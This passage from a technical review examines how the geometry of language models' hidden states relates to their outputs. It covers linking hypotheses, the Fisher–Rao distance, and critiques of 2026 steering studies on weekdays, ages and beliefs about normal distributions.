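Even so, a success rate of nearly 80 per cent among 20 candidates shows that choices carry a lot of information about their source. The same procedure could test claims about curvature. A researcher would fit flat, spherical and hyperbolic maps to a model's judgements, generate artificial judgements from each map, refit all three geometries to each artificial set and count how often the correct one fitted best. Success would show that the method can tell these three maps apart when one of them is the true source, but a real model's judgements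 might come from something other than these three.

### Assumptions that connect a model to its answers

Comparing models with people also requires a rule that connects a measurement of the model to a measurement of people. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* calls such rules linking hypotheses and describes four common ones.

| Measurement in the model | Assumption | Main weakness |
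|---|---|---|
| Distances between hidden states | Closer states correspond to things that people find more alike | Nothing guarantees that the chosen distance is psychologically meaningful |
| Surprisal, the negative log of a word's probability | People take longer over less probable words | Estimates vary between models, and larger models don't always predict reading times better |
| Answers to a prompt | The model's answers are comparable to people's | Answers depend on wording and format, and some models tend to say yes |
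| Length or structure of written reasoning | Longer reasoning corresponds to more mental effort | The text may misrepresent how the model reached its answer |

The review warns that a good fit under one of these assumptions can weaken or vanish under another. For the night sky, gpt-oss-120b could state coordinates accurately even though its hidden states held the weakest map of any model tested. The review recommends using several measures together. Agreement between them makes a claim about geometry more convincing, but two measures can also agree because both reflect the same human text.

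The wording of the question matters for people too. Ennis and Zaidi found that when they didn't tell people how to compare colours, the colours grouped into categories with no natural order. For example, someone may see white and green as equally different from red. The shape of "colour space" found in such an experiment therefore partly reflects the instructions.

Judgements also cover only the distinctions an experimenter thinks to ask about. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that models may use distinctions for which people have no concept. They offer this as a possibility to investigate and have not yet found an example. If such distinctions exist, a list of colours or nouns would probably not reveal them.

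### From neighbours to exact curvature

The claims below run from those that judgements support best to those that they cannot support at all.

1. Which items are close neighbours. Comparisons show this directly for the answers. For hidden states they are only a rough guide, as the forced-choice correlation of 0.43 showed.
2. A minimum number of dimensions. If a model's answers vary smoothly in three independent ways, the hidden states that produce them must also vary in at least three. They could vary in many more.
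3. Order and loops. The order of items around a loop survives any change in the response rule that keeps closer pairs closer. But a loop in the answers need not come from a loop in the hidden states, as the model that counts weekdays illustrates.
4. Whether the answers fit flat space. This requires a limit on the number of dimensions, or a response rule that the experimenter has tested separately.
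5. Whether the answers have the same curvature everywhere. This requires precise matches in many places and planes, and a response rule that doesn't change from one place to another.
6. The value of K for the answers. Rankings leave the unit of length open, so an experimenter can only give K relative to a standard difference.
7. The curvature of the hidden states. Judgements alone cannot establish its value, its sign or whether it is constant. Researchers have to measure the hidden states, justify their choice of distance, and use causal tests to find out whether the model relies on the shape they have found.

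## Does moving along a curve inside a model change its behaviour to match?

If a model represents weekdays in a circle and relies on that circle to answer, moving its hidden state around the circle from Monday to Thursday should move its answer through Tuesday and Wednesday. Two studies from 2026 tested this kind of movement, one on calendars, letters and ages and the other on lists of numbers. In both, moving along a fitted curve changed the outputs in a more orderly way than moving in a straight line. What we can conclude about geometry from these results depends on how the researchers drew their curves and measured the distance between outputs.

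### Outputs on a sphere

The square roots of an output's probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, so the distance between two outputs can be measured along a straight chord or along an arc of the sphere. If a model gives Monday a probability of 0.8 and Tuesday 0.2 after one prompt, and the reverse after another, the two points are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). They are 0.63 apart by chord and 0.64 by arc. The Hellinger distance H is the chord divided by √2, which is 0.45 here, and the Fisher–Rao distance d is twice the arc, which is 1.29. *Aggregation Dispersion* (2026) gives the general relation as H = √2 sin(d/4).

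The statistician C. R. Rao proposed the second distance in 1945, as *Information Geometry of the Probability Simplex* (2019) recounts. Doubling the arcs is a convention equivalent to using a sphere of radius 2, which makes the curvature K 1/4 instead of 1. *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher-Rao Distance* (2023) works out the radius-2 case in detail.

A theorem by Čencov gives the choice of metric a firmer basis. Suppose a model always divides Monday's probability between "Monday" and "monday" in the same proportion. Counting the two spellings separately then adds no information about the day, so it should not change any distances. Up to an overall scale, the Fisher–Rao metric is the only one that always meets this requirement.

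The same outputs can form a different shape when the distance between them is measured differently. *Clustering in Hilbert simplex geometry* (2017) compares the Fisher–Rao distance with three alternatives, including one that adds up the absolute differences in probability. Under that distance, with three possible answers, the outputs at a fixed distance from a given output form a hexagon.

### Three ways to be halfway

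*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) uses KL divergence to derive a flat alternative for the hidden states that a model converts directly into probabilities. Each output has two sets of coordinates, the hidden state itself and the probability-weighted average of the tokens' output vectors. Straight lines in either set give a flat geometry, although neither kind of line is a shortest path under a Riemannian metric.

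The two flat geometries and the sphere disagree about what lies halfway between two outputs. In this invented example, there are only three tokens:

| | "Paris" | "Berlin" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Second output | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Midpoint, straight line in hidden states | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint, Fisher–Rao arc | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.39 |
| Midpoint, straight line in averages | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

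Moving in a straight line between two hidden states makes the model favour outputs that both ends allow. Park and colleagues saw this in an image model, where the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" made a picture of a black-and-white dog much more likely than either end did. Moving in a straight line in the space of averages instead mixes the outputs from the two ends.

They also used the second set of coordinates to steer. In Gemma 3 4B, adding a probe's direction to the hidden state to turn "maintain" into "maintains" also raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to". Adding the same direction to the average instead moved probability from one verb form to the other with less effect on unrelated words. They prove that if the probe captures the concept perfectly, this second method changes the rest of the output as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. The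 resulting path bends through the hidden states but is straight in the geometry that defines it, so a bent path can steer better than a straight one even when that geometry is flat.

### Two curves for each task

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B four kinds of question, such as "What day is four days after Monday?". There were 49 prompts about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters and 909 about ages. They then compared the hidden states with the outputs:

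1. Record the hidden state at layer 28 and the probabilities of the possible answers, with one extra category for all other tokens.
2. Reduce the hidden states to 64 principal components and average them over all prompts with the same correct answer.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the averages.
4. Average the outputs in the same way, take square roots and fit a second curve that stays on the sphere.
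5. Measure distances along both curves and correlate them.

To steer the model from one answer to another, the researchers replaced its hidden state with each of 50 successive points along either the curve or a straight line, and let the model finish its computation each time. They measured each output's distance from the nearest point on the output curve and added up the distances, so a lower total means the outputs were closer to the model's usual ones.

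| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with distance along the output curve: | | | | |
| distance along the hidden-state curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| straight-line distance between hidden states | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Total departure from usual outputs: | | | | |
| steering along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| steering in a straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

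Steering along the curve moved the model's answer steadily through neighbouring values. Steering in a straight line made it jump between non-neighbouring values, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of tokens unrelated to the question exceeded that of every possible answer.

### How much of the match comes from the fitting?

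The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Both curves pass through averages grouped by the same correct answers, in the same order. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied that order. Any two curves through 91 ages in order will have similar relative distances along them, because a gap of 20 years covers about twice as many steps as a gap of ten. If the steps on each curve varied independently between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average, the distances along the two curves would still typically have a correlation of about 0.997.

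The lower correlations for straight-line distances do not solve this problem, because the researchers compared straight-line distances between hidden states with distances along the output curve, not with straight-line distances between outputs. If every age had its own perpendicular direction among both the hidden states and the outputs, all ages would be equally far apart. Distances along curves drawn through the ages in order would still agree almost perfectly, and straight-line distances would still fail to match those along the output curve. The test could therefore give this pattern even if the points had no meaningful arrangement. A similar doubt applies to the arcs between weekdays, which cross gaps between seven clusters.

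The steering results are stronger, because the model itself produces the outputs at each step. But the fitting still gives the curve an advantage, because it makes the curve pass exactly through averages of ordinary hidden states, where one would expect ordinary outputs. When the states represent ages, those averages are so close together that the shape of the curve between them hardly matters. A path of short straight segments between neighbouring averages would be a useful control. If it worked as well as the smooth curve, the order of the states would be enough to explain the success.

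Layer 28 is also near the end of this 32-layer model. The researchers chose a late layer so that the model would already have worked out the answer. The experiment is good evidence that the last few layers respond to a state's position among the ordered answers, and that a straight path leaves the region the model's states usually occupy, but it does not show that the model uses the curve to do the arithmetic.

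### A disagreement about straight lines

The comparison between the two steering methods was also unequal. Straight-line steering replaced all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, while curve steering replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest. When Oozeer and colleagues confined both methods to the same 64 components in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the curve's advantage almost disappeared. On their measure of departure from usual outputs, the curve scored 0.1011 and the straight line 0.1014 for weekdays, and the curve did slightly worse for months and ages.

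This result leaves open how much of the original advantage came from the curve and how much from preserving the rest of the hidden state. It does not refute the original result, because neither method steered well in this experiment. On the weekday task, the most probable token was a weekday at fewer than 5 per cent of the points along either path. The two teams also used different versions of the model and different prompt sets.

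Oozeer and colleagues' own method looks for short paths, measured by the distances between outputs. A small network learns those distances, so the search takes much less computation. To check the method, they also found paths for weekdays using the exact output metric, and these differed from the method's paths by only 0.2 per cent of the distance between the endpoints. Compared with the curve, the method gave more usual outputs on weekdays (0.0085) and months (0.0456 against 0.1152), but less usual ones on letters and ages. They caution that this comparison is also unequal, because their method replaced the whole hidden state.

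The results for ages show why output distance alone does not favour the curve. Steering along the curve passed through 95 per cent of the ages between the start and the target, compared with only 14 per cent for the learned method. If one output puts all its probability on 36 and another puts all of it on 91, the shortest arc between them on the sphere moves probability directly from 36 to 91. A path through every age in between is much longer. In Oozeer and colleagues' experiment, the curve's outputs covered an average Hellinger length of 8.1, although no two outputs can be more than 1 apart.

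The jump that one study counts as unnatural is therefore close to the shortest route by output distance. Wurgaft and colleagues prefer the curve because the model's ordinary states and outputs lie along it, so they use a metric that makes steps longer where hidden states are rare. That is a reasonable choice for steering, but the experiment does not show that it is the only correct metric for the model.

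### From outputs back to hidden states

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for hidden states that would produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line, so any bend in the resulting path of hidden states had to come from matching the outputs or from the limits they placed on the search.

The recovered paths bent towards the hidden-state curve. Their R² fit to it was 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. This is moderate evidence that the link also runs from behaviour back to hidden states. The search used only 32 principal components, and the score ignored movement in directions where the original curve hardly extends. For three tasks, the researchers also penalised hidden states whose lengths strayed from those expected between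 the endpoints. Outputs over seven weekdays can't determine 32 coordinates, so other paths could have produced nearly the same answers.

Another experiment used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Distances along the hidden-state curve and the output curve had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 when the distances between hidden states were measured in a straight line. This match is largely a result of the method, because the researchers calculated the "outputs" from the distances between a hidden state and points on the hidden-state curve. When they used the shortest path between two outputs instead of a path along the output curve, the recovered hidden states also left the hidden-state curve.

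The pictures are better evidence, because the network's decoder generates them. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, whereas steering along the straight line produced blurred cars and sudden jumps. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the company that led this research, describes the straight paths as crossing "voids" that the network can't handle.

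### Surfaces with two coordinates

Most of these tasks vary along one dimension, so their curves cannot have intrinsic curvature. Wurgaft and colleagues also tested two surfaces. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a list of 2,048 words produced by a random walk between neighbouring squares. The hidden states formed a dome, which the researchers attribute to the walk visiting inner squares more often than outer ones. They repeated the procedure with a 9 × 9 cylinder.

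Distances across the fitted surfaces correlated at 0.99 with distances across the output surfaces, compared with 0.90 and 0.81 for straight-line distances. Steering along one coordinate of the grid changed the model's position in that direction and hardly affected its position in the other direction. This is evidence that the model can learn a two-dimensional layout from its prompt and that its outputs depend on both coordinates.

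However, these distances can't be used to calculate curvature, because the researchers measured them along straight lines in the grid's coordinates, which are not always the shortest paths across the surface. On a globe, for example, two places at 60 degrees north, separated by 90 degrees of longitude, are 45 degrees apart along their line of latitude but only 41.4 degrees apart by the shortest route. Errors of this size would badly distort a curvature estimate based on midpoints. A dome's curvature can also differ between its top and its edges.

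### Beliefs about a list of numbers

*The Shape of Beliefs* studies a concept with two continuous dimensions, the mean and standard deviation (spread) of a normal distribution, or bell curve. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from such a distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution, so its hidden states reflect an estimate of both the mean and the standard deviation.

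When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the spread at 100, the hidden states formed a smooth curve. Varying the spread from 20 to 200 at a mean of 500 gave a second curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Hidden states in models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families formed similar shapes.

They then tried to change the mean of the predictions without changing the spread. Moving the hidden state in a straight line from the average for 300 towards the average for 700 raised the mean, but the predictions became much more spread out on the way. Moving it along the fitted curve kept the spread close to 100.

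A second method used linear probes, each trained to recognise one value of the mean. They identified the right mean 87 per cent of the time at the first layer and 99 per cent at the last. However, a probe trained on one pair of means worked poorly on pairs farther along the curve. Steering in one fixed probe direction again widened the spread of predictions. Changing the direction gradually, by combining neighbouring probes, kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500.

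In May 2026, an independent researcher repeated the study and reproduced both curves, along with the main steering results. Two findings about the probes replicated less well, but the curves and the steering along them don't depend on either. The original paper reported that the probe for an untested mean can be estimated accurately from its neighbours. In the reproduction, these estimates were much less accurate, even with the original team's code. The paper also found that the probes need more dimensions in later layers and then fewer in the last one. That final drop disappeared when the researcher trained the probes with a different optimisation method.

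### Which change of belief is natural?

A wider spread is a failure if the aim is to change only the mean, but the model's predictions also widen when it changes its own estimate of the mean. When the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, while the spread grew and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The fitted curve describes the model's settled states, and the model's usual path between two of those states can leave the curve.

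The mathematics of normal distributions gives no single answer either. Take the two distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a spread of 100. Halfway between them, the mean is 500 in all three geometries, but the spread differs:

- A straight line in the hidden states that feed directly into the probabilities keeps the spread at 100, if the outputs are exact normal distributions.
- The shortest Fisher–Rao path through normal distributions raises it to 173.
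- A straight line in the averages, which amounts to mixing the two distributions, raises it to 224.

So even straight-line steering should have kept the spread at 100 in an ideal case. The spread may have grown because the model's outputs are not exact bell curves and this midpoint depends heavily on the probabilities of very unlikely numbers. Either way, the output calculation can widen the spread, so the growth does not measure the intrinsic curvature of the hidden states.

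The curvature of the outputs can be calculated in advance. For normal distributions with mean μ and spread σ, the squared length of a small Fisher–Rao step is

(dμ² + 2dσ²)/σ².

This is a hyperbolic plane with K = −1/2 everywhere. If the model's predictions were exactly normal, its outputs would form a surface of constant negative curvature inside a sphere of constant positive curvature. That would follow from the task and the choice of metric, regardless of the shape of the hidden states.

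The hidden states also form a surface when the mean and spread vary together, but *The Shape of Beliefs* does not estimate its intrinsic curvature, K. The researchers tested whether they could rebuild the surface by adding movement along the curve for the mean to movement along the curve for the spread. If this had worked and the two movements were perpendicular, the surface would have been intrinsically flat, however much the two curves bent. The reconstruction had large errors away from the two original curves, so the surface may be intrinsically curved. Finding out would require measuring the shortest distances along the surface between points on a dense grid of means and spreads.
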